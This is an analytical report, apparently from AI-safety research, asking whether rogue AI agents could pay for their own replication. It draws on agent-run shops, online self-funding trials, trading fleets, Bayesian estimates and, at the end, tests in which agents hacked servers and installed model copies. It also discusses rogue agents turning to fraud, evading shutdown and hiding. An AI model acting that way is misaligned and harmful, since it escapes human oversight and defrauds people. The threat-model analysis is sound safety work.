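On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the cause was the model's limited context window (the amount of text it can process at once), because Mona could no longer take past orders into account once they dropped out of the window. If she was right, a better record of past orders might fix many of these mistakes without a more capable model, much as showing Claudius its purchase costs did in Project Vend.

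Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that a screen in the café in June showed a balance of 18,486 kronor, down from 300,000 (about $28,000) on 15 March, a loss of 93.8% in under three months. The starting figure is higher than the $21,000 in the May reports, perhaps because Andon Labs had added money or because the sources define the budget differently.

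Andon Labs had by then switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models managed the business. The barista found the new version fussier. It checked stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. When a reporter asked for a bun, the barista said Mona hadn't ordered any. Mona also booked a 150-person event without telling the staff, and scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key or door code. The comparison is weak evidence of which model manages better, because the café paid its opening costs under Gemini and GPT-5.5 started with a nearly empty account.

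The café was still open in November but unprofitable. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that it recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's token costs matched or exceeded revenue.

This is the most useful number from any of the shops for judging whether an agent could support itself, because it leaves out the costs that only a café has. On those days, Mona couldn't have paid for its own model calls even if the rent, baristas and coffee beans had been free. The amounts are small. Nine purchases at $5 each would bring in $45, so $45 of tokens would use up that day's revenue.

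Over the summer the café was throwing away unsold pastries, so Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether, which made things worse. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* reports that by November, when Mona was running on a newer OpenAI model, the only food left was a chocolate ball wrapped in plastic, and lunchtime customers walked out. Cutting waste can make an agent's money last longer if the savings exceed the lost sales, but here it drove away customers while the café still had to pay for rent, wages and tokens.

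The café's survival suggests outside support. To last from early June to mid-November on 18,486 kronor, it could have lost an average of no more than about 120 kronor ($11) a day. On the June visit, it had lost 715 kronor before lunch. Andon Labs has almost certainly put in more money or taken some costs off the café's books, which makes it a sponsor in the sense used earlier. An Andon Labs employee who lived nearby also looked after the till and the technical side, though she rarely came in.

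The table sets out the finances of each trial. "Tokens" means the cost of running the model.

| Trial | Reported revenue | Costs counted | Costs left out or unclear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one (2025) | No total published | Stock; hourly fee for physical labour | Tokens, rent | Lost money |
| Project Vend, phase two (2025) | $2,649 partway through one quarter, by the AI CEO's count | Stock | Tokens, rent, human supervision | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
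| Wall Street Journal test (2025) | No total published | Stock | Tokens, rent, staff time | Bankrupt; lost hundreds of dollars |
| Andon Market (April to September 2026) | Less than the token bill | Unclear, but not all of rent, wages and tokens | At least part of rent, wages or tokens | $100,000 down to $60,000; full loss probably over $76,000 |
| Stockholm café (April to November 2026) | $5,700 by about mid-May; under ten purchases on most days in November | Set-up and stock; others unclear | Possibly rent, wages or tokens | 93.8% of starting money gone by June; still unprofitable in November |

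## Agents asked to cover their own costs online

An agent that works online wouldn't have most of the expenses that ruined the shops and the café, such as rent, stock and wages. Online trials come closest to the replication scenario because the work is digital and the main expense is running the agent itself.

In August 2026 a developer in Poland gave an agent a server, a wallet holding 21.5 USDC (a digital currency pegged to the dollar) and the sole task of paying for itself. A month later the wallet held 22.61 USDC. The agent had earned 1.11 USDC, less than four cents a day, while its server cost about $10 a day.

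The developer wrote that the agent fell short by a factor of roughly 125, but by his own figures, 30 days at $10 comes to $300, about 270 times what the agent earned. A factor of 125 would fit two weeks of server costs, or a server at under $5 a day, and he admits that the $10 is an estimate. If it leaves out model calls, the shortfall is even larger. Even the cheapest arrangement priced earlier, a small model on a $4-a-day card, would have cost over 100 times the agent's income.

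The agent's work seems to have been acceptable. It entered 50 bounties, which are tasks that people post online with a reward. Nobody rejected any of its entries, and it came first twice, once against 128 people. All its income came from bounties, so the two wins must have paid almost nothing or not yet paid out. It never sold anything, and twelve small programs that the developer had listed on Apify, a marketplace for web-automation tools, had no users.

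The wallet's balance is public, so anyone can check it. The rest of the evidence is one developer's account of one agent, given in an appeal for $8,000 to continue the project, and the agent helped write the appeal. The developer concedes that he can't tell from the trial whether agents are unable to cover their own costs or his agent just wasn't good enough.

### How many buyers there are

The developer blames a lack of buyers, and he tried to count them by looking at x402, a payment system meant for software agents. When an agent asks a website for something that costs money, the site replies with a price, the agent signs a payment in USDC, and an intermediary records it on a blockchain. On 21 August he found 15,155 listings on the x402 registry, with about $32,000 in sales over 30 days. One gift-card seller took in 68% of that money, and the median listing made two cents a month.

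Excluding the gift cards, all the other sellers shared about $10,200 in sales. That would pay for 34 servers for 30 days at $10 a day each, assuming the agents on them made every sale and had no other costs.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar figure using a different method. They examined every x402 payment they could identify between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, the blockchain that carries most of them, and found 137 million payments worth $44.1 million. They then traced where the paying wallets got their money and where the receiving wallets sent it.

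Only 15% of the payments reached anyone outside the payer's group. In 21%, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated inside a closed group. The other 64% went between wallets that shared a source of funds or showed other signs of a link.

Faking payments costs the payer almost nothing, because the intermediary covers the blockchain fee. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. Another 337 wallets made 31.5 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to the wallet that had funded them.

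Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 that services in the x402 catalogue received from payers with no apparent link to them. That is about $20,000 per 30 days, not far from the developer's $32,000. The true figure could be much higher, because about $12.8 million, or $1.4 million per 30 days, went to recipients outside the payer's group. Nearly all of these recipients were unidentified wallets, some of which may belong to private services with real customers.

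This helps explain why published totals are so much higher. PaymentsJournal's *Agentic Commerce Traffic on Coinbase's Protocol Has Yet to Accelerate*, citing CoinDesk, gives about $28,000 a day, nearly as much as the developer counted in a month. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that volume later fell 77% from its peak. That fall is weak evidence about demand, since Ling and colleagues found that the largest swings came from a few operators starting and stopping their own campaigns.

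According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, the main rival, a payment system from the companies Stripe and Tempo, handled only about $25,000 in its first few weeks in spring 2026, so it isn't obviously a better place to sell.

Few sellers would have earned enough to keep an agent running. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base shared 811 recipient wallets, and only 624 of those had ever received a payment. The median total received by those 624 was $3.96. Only 97 had received $100 or more, which would pay for ten days of the Polish developer's server.

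In *agent economy report* (2026), mycel, itself an agent hoping to sell services, found evidence of revenue for only two of at least 27 registered agents. It estimated that the better earner made $50 to $200 a month. The top of that range is just under $7 a day, which is enough to run the small model but not the $93 a day needed to run a leading model through a paid interface. One agent's estimate of another's income is weak evidence, but mycel's count does include agents with no known revenue.

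A market this small would limit even a very capable agent, however many copies it made, if it sold only to other agents. But agents can also sell to people, who buy far more online than software does. People posted the bounties that brought in the Polish agent's only income. The x402 figures therefore show fairly well how far the much-advertised economy of agents paying agents has developed, but they are a poor guide to what an agent could earn from human customers.

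### Two fleets of trading agents

Trading cryptocurrency is an obvious way for an agent to try to fund itself, because it requires no customers and little more than a wallet. DX Research Group, a company that builds trading agents, has published results for two large fleets. The results cover all the agents in each fleet, which avoids the usual problem of only successful agents being reported.

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe the first fleet in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. Users put real money, in the cryptocurrency ether, into 3,505 vaults, each with its own agent. The agents traded 12 meme coins for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users could write a strategy and set five sliders for preferences such as risk and trade size, but only the agent could choose the trades. Every agent ran on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B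 and had to decide about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait.

Each trade carried a 2.3% fee, so a coin had to rise by about 4.8% after purchase before the agent could sell it at a profit. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median vault lost about half its value and 16.2% finished in profit. Yet together, users withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. Presumably the smaller vaults lost a larger share of their money, or the bigger ones left much of theirs untraded.

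These results look worse for the agents than they are. Because only agents could trade, one agent's gain came largely at another's expense, and the group as a whole lost what it paid in fees, about $460,000 on $20 million of trades. Even if all the agents had been highly skilled traders, they would have lost money on average. Some users also gave poor instructions. Users who specified when to sell, or changed particular settings, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who only asked the agent to beat the market.

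The results also make the agents look more profitable than they were. Barton and colleagues counted a vault as profitable if it ended with more than the user had put in, after trading fees but not the cost of running the model. The fleet used roughly 70 billion tokens, or about 950,000 per agent per day. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's price of $2 per million input tokens, that would be almost $2 a day for each agent, and more if the model wrote many of the tokens.

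On the third day, 1,544 of the first fleet's 3,454 active agents bought the same coin within an hour. They couldn't communicate, but they ran the same model on the same market data. If a rogue agent copied itself and all the copies traded, they would share a model too, so they might make the same trades at the same time and drive up the price for one another.

The second fleet used live prices from Hyperliquid, a real exchange. Between June and August 2026, users created more than 500 agents to trade perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. Most agents had a simulated account of $10,000, while a small group traded real money. By 26 July the fleet had lost $217,000, mostly in simulated money. It would have lost $148,000 even without fees, so fees explain only about a third of the loss.

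Barton and colleagues compared this fleet with 1,961 ordinary traders on the same exchange who had between $1,000 and $100,000 in their accounts:

| Measure, August 2026 | Agents | Ordinary traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money, over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per completed trade, over four days | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Active accounts ahead over the week | 15% | 53% |

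The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. The ordinary traders came from a leaderboard, which may have favoured successful ones. The agents had an advantage because their simulated trades never moved the market price and left out the regular payments that holders of these contracts make to each other. The test also lasted only four days. Barton and colleagues warn that trades opened on the same day tend to rise and fall together, so the several hundred trades are much weaker evidence than they appear.

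Many of the losses came from simple faults in how the agents traded. They typically borrowed to make bets five times the size of the money they put up, whether the market was calm or volatile. Forced closures, which happen when a bet made with borrowed money loses too much, made up 3% of positions and 74% of gross losses. A rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position. But none of the 16 exit rules tested would have turned a profit, so the fleet still would not have paid for itself.

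A more expensive model did not help either. The researchers replayed 416 recorded trading situations to three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Running the test cost $8.25 with the model most of the fleet used and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5. An agent paying its own bills would have spent about 25 times as much for no measurable improvement, at least on short-term trades like these.

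### Holding on to money

An agent that earns enough can still go broke if it wastes its money. Project Vend's shopkeeper, for example, wasted money on metal cubes. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), from the payments company BlockRun, tested spending separately from earning. It gave 12 models small budgets to buy financial data. The payments were in real USDC, but the sellers were simulated, and some tried to cheat.

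In 108 cases, a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought, and the agent paid in 52 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of its requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine.

The best models, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, each completed 79 of the 80 payment tasks without a payment or budget error. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model priced earlier, passed only 12 of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers or similar traps. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest to run on the benchmark's research questions, passed two. An agent that can't access or afford the best closed models would be easier to cheat.

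The sums were tiny, though, and an agent can fail the benchmark despite spending less than one that passes. In one task, a seller asked for another $0.001 for a company filing. Opus refused and bought the filing from someone else for $0.010, bringing its total spending to $0.022. Sonnet paid the extra charge and spent $0.013 in total. Chen and colleagues passed Opus and failed Sonnet, which is reasonable if the test is whether a client can trust the agent, but Sonnet finished with more money. Sonnet's habit of paying extra charges would become expensive only if the charges were larger or if sellers noticed and kept asking.

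At these prices, an agent spends far more on its own model calls than it loses to dishonest sellers. On a separate set of research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $2.20 per question on model calls and less than one cent on data. Each task was run only once. BlockRun also operates the service the agents used to buy model calls, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge agents' spending.

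Some agents have had the opposite problem and refused to spend anything. Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues offered 11 agents a card with $5 on it to use however they liked (*AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, written for a humorous computer science conference). Seven refused, one stalled and three gave the money to charity. An agent that won't use a payment card would have trouble renewing its server. However, a stranger offering card details looks like fraud, and these agents had no bills to pay. The benchmark's agents, which had a budget and a task, spent readily.

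### Automaton and other self-funding designs

Automaton is the project whose aims come closest to the replication scenario. The developer Sigil Wen released the open-source software in early 2026 under the name Conway Research, which describes it as a "self-improving, self-replicating, sovereign AI agent" and says, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." An automaton creates a cryptocurrency wallet, buys computing power and can edit its own code. If it earns enough, it can start child agents that inherit its basic rules and have to find their own ways to survive.

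Nobody seems to have published audited earnings for an automaton. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, says the agent's goal is to cover its own costs. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, a highly critical analysis of the project, warns that the threat of running out of money could push an agent to break its rules, but judges that current versions probably can't do serious harm. It gives no earnings figures either.

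The public code is good evidence that somebody has built software that lets an agent hold money, rent a server and start a copy, but not that any automaton has paid for a copy out of its earnings. Wen reported buying more servers to house automatons, which suggests that people were running them, but the owners could have been paying with their own money. Conway sells computing power to the agents, so it can make money from an automaton that never earns anything.

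*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on a blockchain that pays a charge for every cycle it runs and can't continue once its balance falls too low. The agent's designers say that an agent that also earns enough to support itself is "not yet realised".

An agent may find it easier to copy itself than to earn the money to keep running. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a program that rents a server with bitcoin and shares freely licensed videos from it, with no language model making the decisions. The program checks its balance every twelve hours. If it can afford another server and still keep a reserve, normally enough for 90 days, it rents one, installs a copy of itself and gives the copy 40% of its remaining bitcoin.

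The researchers ran the program against replicas of the bitcoin network and a server-rental market. Starting with €10,000 and no income, it grew to 33 servers before the money ran out on day 153. With simulated income, it kept 40 to 80 servers running over 510 days, replacing those that expired. The test involved no real customers, hostile hosts or expensive AI chips, but it shows that ordinary software can manage the renting and copying as long as somebody supplies the income.

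### Success stories and selective reporting

Personal logs offer the most favorable evidence that agents can earn money. In *I gave my AI agent $50*, a post on the forum Indie Hackers, an owner describes challenging his agent, Earendel, to earn enough for a $750 computer. The agent wrote and sold collections of prompts, making $880.30 from 26 paid sales within a week in February 2026.

Very little of that came from ordinary demand for prompts. By the fifth day, Earendel had made only a little over $25. Then a few large payments arrived, including ones of $150 and $185, for a product that buyers could get for $12. The owner thought that they were "voting for the experiment, not just buying a PDF". The owner's Reddit post about the project had drawn over 200,000 views. He also solved CAPTCHAs, approved the agent's tweets and set up its software.

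The money was real, but people would probably lose interest in an AI buying its own computer if thousands of agents tried it. A rogue agent in hiding couldn't publicise its story the same way. The owner's figures also leave out the cost of Earendel's model calls, so they don't show that it broke even.

A less successful agent, writing as samiopenlife, reports only one paid job in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, building a bot for a client in its second week. Two publishing sites then suspended its accounts without explanation, and buyers on a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids. Its spending figure is its $30 daily budget multiplied by 79 days, so the actual model bill may have been lower. This log also ends with a request for support, offering a $5 collection of essays that would have to sell six copies a day to cover the agent's budget.

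Readers can't estimate from either log how often agents succeed, because owners choose which results to publish. Suppose 1,000 people each give an agent $50, and ten of the agents make a good profit. If half of the successful owners write about it, but only one in a hundred of the others do, readers will see five successes and about ten failures, so a 1% success rate will look like about 33%. The agent mentioned earlier that reportedly made $200 in a week from blog posts could easily be a similarly rare success.

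The choice of when to stop counting can also mislead. Earendel's owner announced a success once the agent had passed its target, after two exceptional days. If he had chosen in advance to report after five days, he would have reported that the agent had made about $25.

A platform called build or die could in principle supply better figures. Its agents pay for model calls from a deposit and can sell services through x402. According to build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups*, each agent's public profile shows its spending, its remaining balance and whether it is still running, so someone could follow every agent from its first deposit. The platform's *Graveyard* lists 66 agents that have stopped, but some were test bots and others were shut down by their users. Nobody can calculate a survival rate from that list without also knowing how many agents are still running and whether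 earnings or new deposits fund them.

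## Whether these failures tell us about a rogue agent

The sceptical argument from the shops and the online trials has four premises:

1. To keep replicating for long, an agent needs earned income.
2. Agents in field experiments fail to earn enough to cover their operating costs.
3. A rogue agent would do no better than the agents in those experiments.
4. This will stay true for as long as the scenarios are a concern.

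If all four premises hold, rogue agents won't replicate for long. The trials support the second fairly well, though Project Vend's second phase is a partial exception. The first fails if agents can get computing power without paying for it, and the fourth depends on how fast models improve.

The third premise is easy to mistake for part of the second. The agents in the trials worked for people who wanted them to succeed, and they followed rules that a rogue agent might ignore. Some of these differences would help a rogue agent and others would hurt it.

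How much each difference explains depends on its size relative to the shortfall. A handicap that halved an agent's income might explain why the Stockholm café couldn't pay for its model calls on days when their cost roughly matched its revenue, but it couldn't explain the losses of the Polish agent, whose server cost about 270 times what it earned.

Premise 3 is also a claim about every rogue agent, while most of the trials show how a typical agent performs. A replication scenario needs only one line of copies that earns enough to cover its costs.

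### What held the agents back

Developers train commercial models to be helpful, which is a handicap when running a shop. After Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic wrote that the agents had made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Staff had tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below the market price. Luna was also lenient with its employees, letting 27 late arrivals pass without a warning, according to the German trade publication etailment (2026). Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that more ruthless models had made more money in tests.

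A rogue agent wouldn't necessarily be ruthless, though, because it would still be the same model with the same training. Somebody who wants a tougher negotiator has to retrain an open-weight model or write better instructions.

The handicap may also be shrinking. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried out Vendo, a buying agent from Andon Labs, and immediately tried to break it. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that one editor forged a letter on hotel stationery that named senior Fortune staff, and that Vendo rejected it. In any case, agreeableness explains little about the online trials, because nobody haggled with the trading agents and the Polish agent never had a customer to offer a discount.

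The trials also measured only more or less honest work. Vendo refused to buy firearms, or marijuana in a state where it is legal. The agents in dutchaiagency's *Survival experiment*, a hobbyist's log, looked for programmers with a problem, read their code, and offered a review for 25 USDC or a fix for 60 USDC, one programmer at a time. They earned nothing and spent 1 USDC. An agent willing to send the same offer to 100,000 strangers, or to take the money and do no work, might have earned something.

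Qu and colleagues expect that an agent optimising for steady revenue may discover that illegal or grey-market work pays substantially better than honest work. They point to spam, phishing and other scams for which people already use language models. The difference in pay is hard to measure because nobody can lawfully let an agent defraud real people. The omission of illegal work is probably the most important way the trials could understate a rogue agent's earnings.

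Even so, the trials of honest work give some evidence about dishonest work, since a fraudster also has to find targets, keep many conversations straight and collect the money. Vendo struggled to keep its conversations straight. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. Training may also hold a rogue agent back. Qu and colleagues think a well-aligned model would be less likely to turn to crime, though they don't expect alignment to prevent it entirely.

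Rent and wages are the shops' most obvious handicap. They made Andon Market's loss much bigger, but Luna wouldn't have covered its own running costs even without them. etailment puts the store's revenue over about five months at roughly $20,000. The model bill, which Andon Labs pays to Anthropic, was also about $20,000. (SFGate's reporter put revenue far below the model bill, so these are the more favorable figures.) If the goods cost half their shelf price, the store had $10,000 left to pay for $20,000 of model calls, before rent and wages.

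Some of that bill was for jobs that only a physical shop needs, such as watching the security cameras and planning shifts, so an online agent might run more cheaply. But it would also lose passing customers. Claudius had an office full of customers a few steps from its fridge, while the Polish agent paid no rent but found almost no buyers. The Polish agent's owner reports in *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, his crowdfunding appeal on Manifund, that none of the 290 agents offering services on OpenTask, another marketplace he checked, had ever won a contract.

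Finally, a rogue agent with many copies could try many lines of work at once. If each copy has a 1% chance of finding something that pays, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 copies succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The successful copy could then share its method with the others.

However, a hundred month-long attempts would cost $30,000 at the Polish agent's $10 a day. They also wouldn't be independent, because copies of one model tend to try the same things, as when 1,544 trading agents bought the same coin within an hour. If the 100 copies amounted to only ten different attempts, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 10%. And a method that supports one copy may not earn enough to support a hundred.

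The field results also come from more than a few attempts. The trading fleets had thousands of agents. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines, six models and more than 500 users. Together the machines sold over $14,000 of goods, or about $2,000 each. The company notes that this figure is sales, not profit.

### Elicitation

Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform as well as it can, by improving its prompts, tools and scaffold or by training it further. A failed trial shows what one model did with one scaffold, and the same model might do much better with another, so the failure doesn't prove that the model can't do the job.

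Neither phase of Project Vend came close to showing how well a model could run a shop, because Anthropic used models that it had not trained for shopkeeping. After the first phase, Anthropic suggested that developers could train models for this work by rewarding sound business decisions and discouraging bad ones, such as selling heavy metals at a loss.

Andon Labs wasn't trying very hard to make money either. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders opened the store to stress-test Luna rather than to make a profit. Petersson said on a podcast that it was fine for parts of the automation not to work, because the failures show how far off full automation is. An owner who needed the profit would presumably have stopped Luna from charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

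Project Vend's second phase suggests that better elicitation can help a lot, although newer models may explain part of the improvement. But none of the 16 exit rules that researchers tried on the second trading fleet would have made it profitable. Elicitation probably helps most when an agent already has willing buyers but is losing money through avoidable mistakes, and it can't do much about a lack of buyers.

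A sceptic can reply that an escaped agent has no team tuning its scaffold either. In Project Vend, people diagnosed Claudius's mistakes and changed its tools to prevent them. A rogue agent would have to do both itself. The post under Luna's name includes the line "I can't work around broken infrastructure" about the broken checkout tool.

Qu and colleagues agree agents can't yet modify themselves reliably. An agent that rewrites its own prompts, memory or strategy may break something that used to work. Agents also treat their own earlier output as fact, so a small error near the start of a long job can ruin the rest of it. Qu and colleagues don't think larger models alone will solve these problems.

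The reply is convincing for an agent that escapes with whatever software it happens to have. A lightly tuned agent working without help is a better guide to how that agent would perform than the best results anyone could get from the model. The reply is less convincing if the agent takes a good scaffold with it or downloads a published one.

The reply hardly applies to an agent that a person launches on purpose, so how much elicitation matters depends heavily on where the rogue agent came from. That person could spend months tuning the agent on real customers and wait until it makes a profit before leaving it to run unsupervised. Every copy would benefit from that work, at least until platforms changed their rules or the market changed.

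### What kept the agents going

The agents in the trials had a lot of help that a rogue agent wouldn't have, starting with money. The Polish agent's 21.5 USDC would have paid for about two days of its server, but it ran for a month because its owner paid the bill. Luna started with $100,000, and someone else paid its Anthropic bill. Starting money doesn't make an agent better at business, but it gives it time to recover from mistakes.

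One of the better online results depends on similar help. Cairn, an agent running on Claude Fable 5, reports in *Open source trust rails for the agent economy* that it earned about $181 in its first five days, in August 2026, by selling answers to questions, a field manual and technical reports. That $36 a day is about a thousand times what the Polish agent made and more than three times the cost of that agent's server.

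But Cairn runs only a few times a day, on a subscription with a limited quota, so its revenue doesn't have to cover round-the-clock model calls at list prices. It asked donors for $3,000, or roughly $16 a day, to pay for about six months of model use for its free public work. It gave no figure for the model use in its paid work. The revenue figure is also self-reported and covers only the opening days, when curiosity about a new project is likely to be highest.

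Cairn also has a legal owner. A US company belonging to a human partner signs its agreements, and the partner must approve every payment. Cairn argues that an agent selling its work has no legal identity or credit history, and that it could have faked any reputation it has in an afternoon. Cairn therefore publishes its decisions, sales and mistakes for buyers to check, which a rogue agent could hardly do while hiding.

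A shop needs a legal owner because somebody has to sign the lease and employ the staff, as Andon Labs did for Luna. An online agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can manage with less. Qu and colleagues name companies that sell model calls for cryptocurrency and describe cloud services that are starting to accept it. Earning money without a bank is harder than spending it, because the agent can only sell to customers who will pay an anonymous wallet, and the x402 figures suggest that few of them are buying yet.

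People also rescued the agents from bad decisions, though not all of these rescues would have mattered to a rogue agent. According to etailment, Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees made sure of it themselves. An agent that is already hiding from the authorities may ignore shift rules, or go ahead with a deal like the onion contract that Anthropic's staff stopped. The safeguards that protected the agents' money, such as the human check on each of Claudius's purchases, would matter more, because a rogue agent would have to bear the losses itself.

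Publicity helped some agents more than others. Andon Market's website advertises coverage by the New York Times, USA Today and NBC, and the store sells art prints "from your AI store owner", but an SFGate reporter who visited in September found no customers, according to Slashdot. By then, the store would probably have lost little income without the publicity, while Earendel, the prompt-selling agent, would have lost most of its income.

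Nobody was trying to shut any of these agents down. The closest case is in Cairn's account. A stranger found a flaw that allowed a replay attack, in which an attacker reuses an old payment message. According to the account, Cairn fixed the flaw the same day. Someone also tried address poisoning, planting a lookalike wallet address in the hope that the victim would later send money to it.

A rogue agent would face thieves like these as well as hosting companies and authorities. In the earlier example, each copy needed a surplus of $10 a day to replace the copies that were shut down, far more than the Polish agent earned before costs. Hiding would also reduce its income, because an agent that keeps changing servers and accounts can't build up regular customers. Agents may not be good at hiding, either. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies were significantly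 weaker at stealth and at modelling adversaries than at engineering work whose results are easy to check.

For an agent that earns money honestly, the help the tested agents had seems to outweigh their handicaps, particularly online. The online agents paid no shop rent or wages, and most had an owner covering some of the bills and nobody hunting them, yet most still earned far too little. Premise 3 therefore looks right for an escaped agent looking for honest work. It is much weaker for an agent that commits fraud or one that a capable person has spent months tuning.

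### How far the failures should change an estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much a failed trial should change someone's mind. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose someone who hasn't seen any trials thinks there is a 30% chance that current agents could break even in rogue conditions, meaning without a sponsor or legal identity and with people trying to shut them down.

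Suppose also that weak results are 60% likely if this is true, because handicaps such as rent could make even a capable agent fail. If it is false, weak results are 95% likely. After seeing weak results, the estimate should be:

*(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21*

The estimate falls from 30% to about 21%, a fairly small change for a result that sounds damning. If the trial represented rogue conditions so well that a capable agent would have only a 10% chance of doing badly in it, the estimate would fall to about 4%. The table shows both cases for different starting estimates.

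| Estimate before the trials | After weak results, if a capable agent fails 60% of the time | After weak results, if a capable agent fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 30% | 21% | 4% |
| 70% | 60% | 20% |

Most of the disagreement about premise 3 is about the 60% figure. Each handicap raises it by giving a capable agent another reason to fail, and each kind of help lowers it. If a trial provides a free server and a friendly owner, we would learn more about a rogue agent from a failure than from a success, which would tell us little. An agent that could support itself while people hunted it ought to manage easily when somebody else pays for the server.

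The figure also depends on what counts as breaking even. If only honest work counts, the online trials are reasonably close to the real thing, and a figure below 60% seems fair, though not as low as 10%, because a hobbyist's agent may simply be badly built. If fraud counts too, an agent could be capable of supporting itself and still fail nearly every honest trial. A figure of 90% would lower the estimate only from 30% to 29%. Two people who agree on the results of the shops and the online trials can therefore still draw very different conclusions if only one of them counts income from fraud.

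Several failed trials together should count for more than one, but for less than the same number of independent ones. Five independent failures, each with the original 60% and 95%, would lower the estimate to about 4%, as low as a single highly representative trial would. The real trials are far from independent. Andon Labs was involved in all of the shops, many of the agents ran on Claude models, and nearly all stuck to legal work. If the agents failed for a shared reason, such as a poor scaffold or a refusal to cheat, the later failures add very little evidence to the first.

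A success would change the estimate much more than a failure does. With the original figures, a good result has a 40% chance if agents can break even in rogue conditions and a 5% chance if they can't, so seeing one would raise the estimate from 30% to about 77%. The good results so far are weaker evidence, because publicity or a sponsor could have produced them even if no agent could support itself in rogue conditions. If such help raised the 5% to 20%, the estimate would rise only to about 46%. It would rise even less if owners mostly publish their successes.

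## Surviving without earned income

The first premise of the sceptical argument is that an agent needs earned income to keep replicating for long. That would be false if an agent could run on other people's computers without permission, spend stolen money, find a sponsor, or make a starting balance last long enough. The evidence is strongest for running on other people's computers, because researchers have watched agents copy themselves across weakly defended test machines. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) counts breaking out of a test environment and breaking into someone else's system as things agents have already done in real incidents, but describes full escape as still hypothetical.

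### Running on other people's computers

An agent running on a stranger's machine pays nothing for inference or cloud servers, usually its two largest costs. When an attempt fails, it loses time rather than money. It might still need some money for outside tools and transaction fees.

Palisade Research, a lab that studies AI security, tested whether agents could get computing power this way. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to break into a server, copy a language model and its scaffold onto it, and start the model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%.

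Those rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. With refusals included, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 40 runs, or about 73%. The Claude models have no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead of copying themselves. The Qwen models in the table copied themselves, and they succeeded more often than Opus 4 but less often than Opus 4.6.

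| Model | Took full control of the server | Ended with a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

The rate rose from 6% to 81% because Opus 4.6 was much better than Opus 4 at moving a large model and starting it up, not because it was better at hacking. Opus 4 took control of the server in every run, but it copied the model's weights across in only 8 of 36 and got the model working in two. An agent that rents its servers needs the same skill, so the result also suggests that failed attempts now add less to such an agent's copying costs. We can learn little from it about whether newer models can break into better-defended machines.

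The servers in the test were easy targets because each had a single simple flaw and no defences, and the agent's instructions named the machine to attack. Palisade published a simulator based on these results, in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. At that rate, the number of copies doubles about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an endless supply of equally weak machines, and Palisade calls its output an upper limit.

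Success rates also fell further along a chain of copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third, although the servers had different flaws and may not have been equally hard. In one demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada and installed itself on servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the test, so the demonstration doesn't show how long the copies would have lasted.

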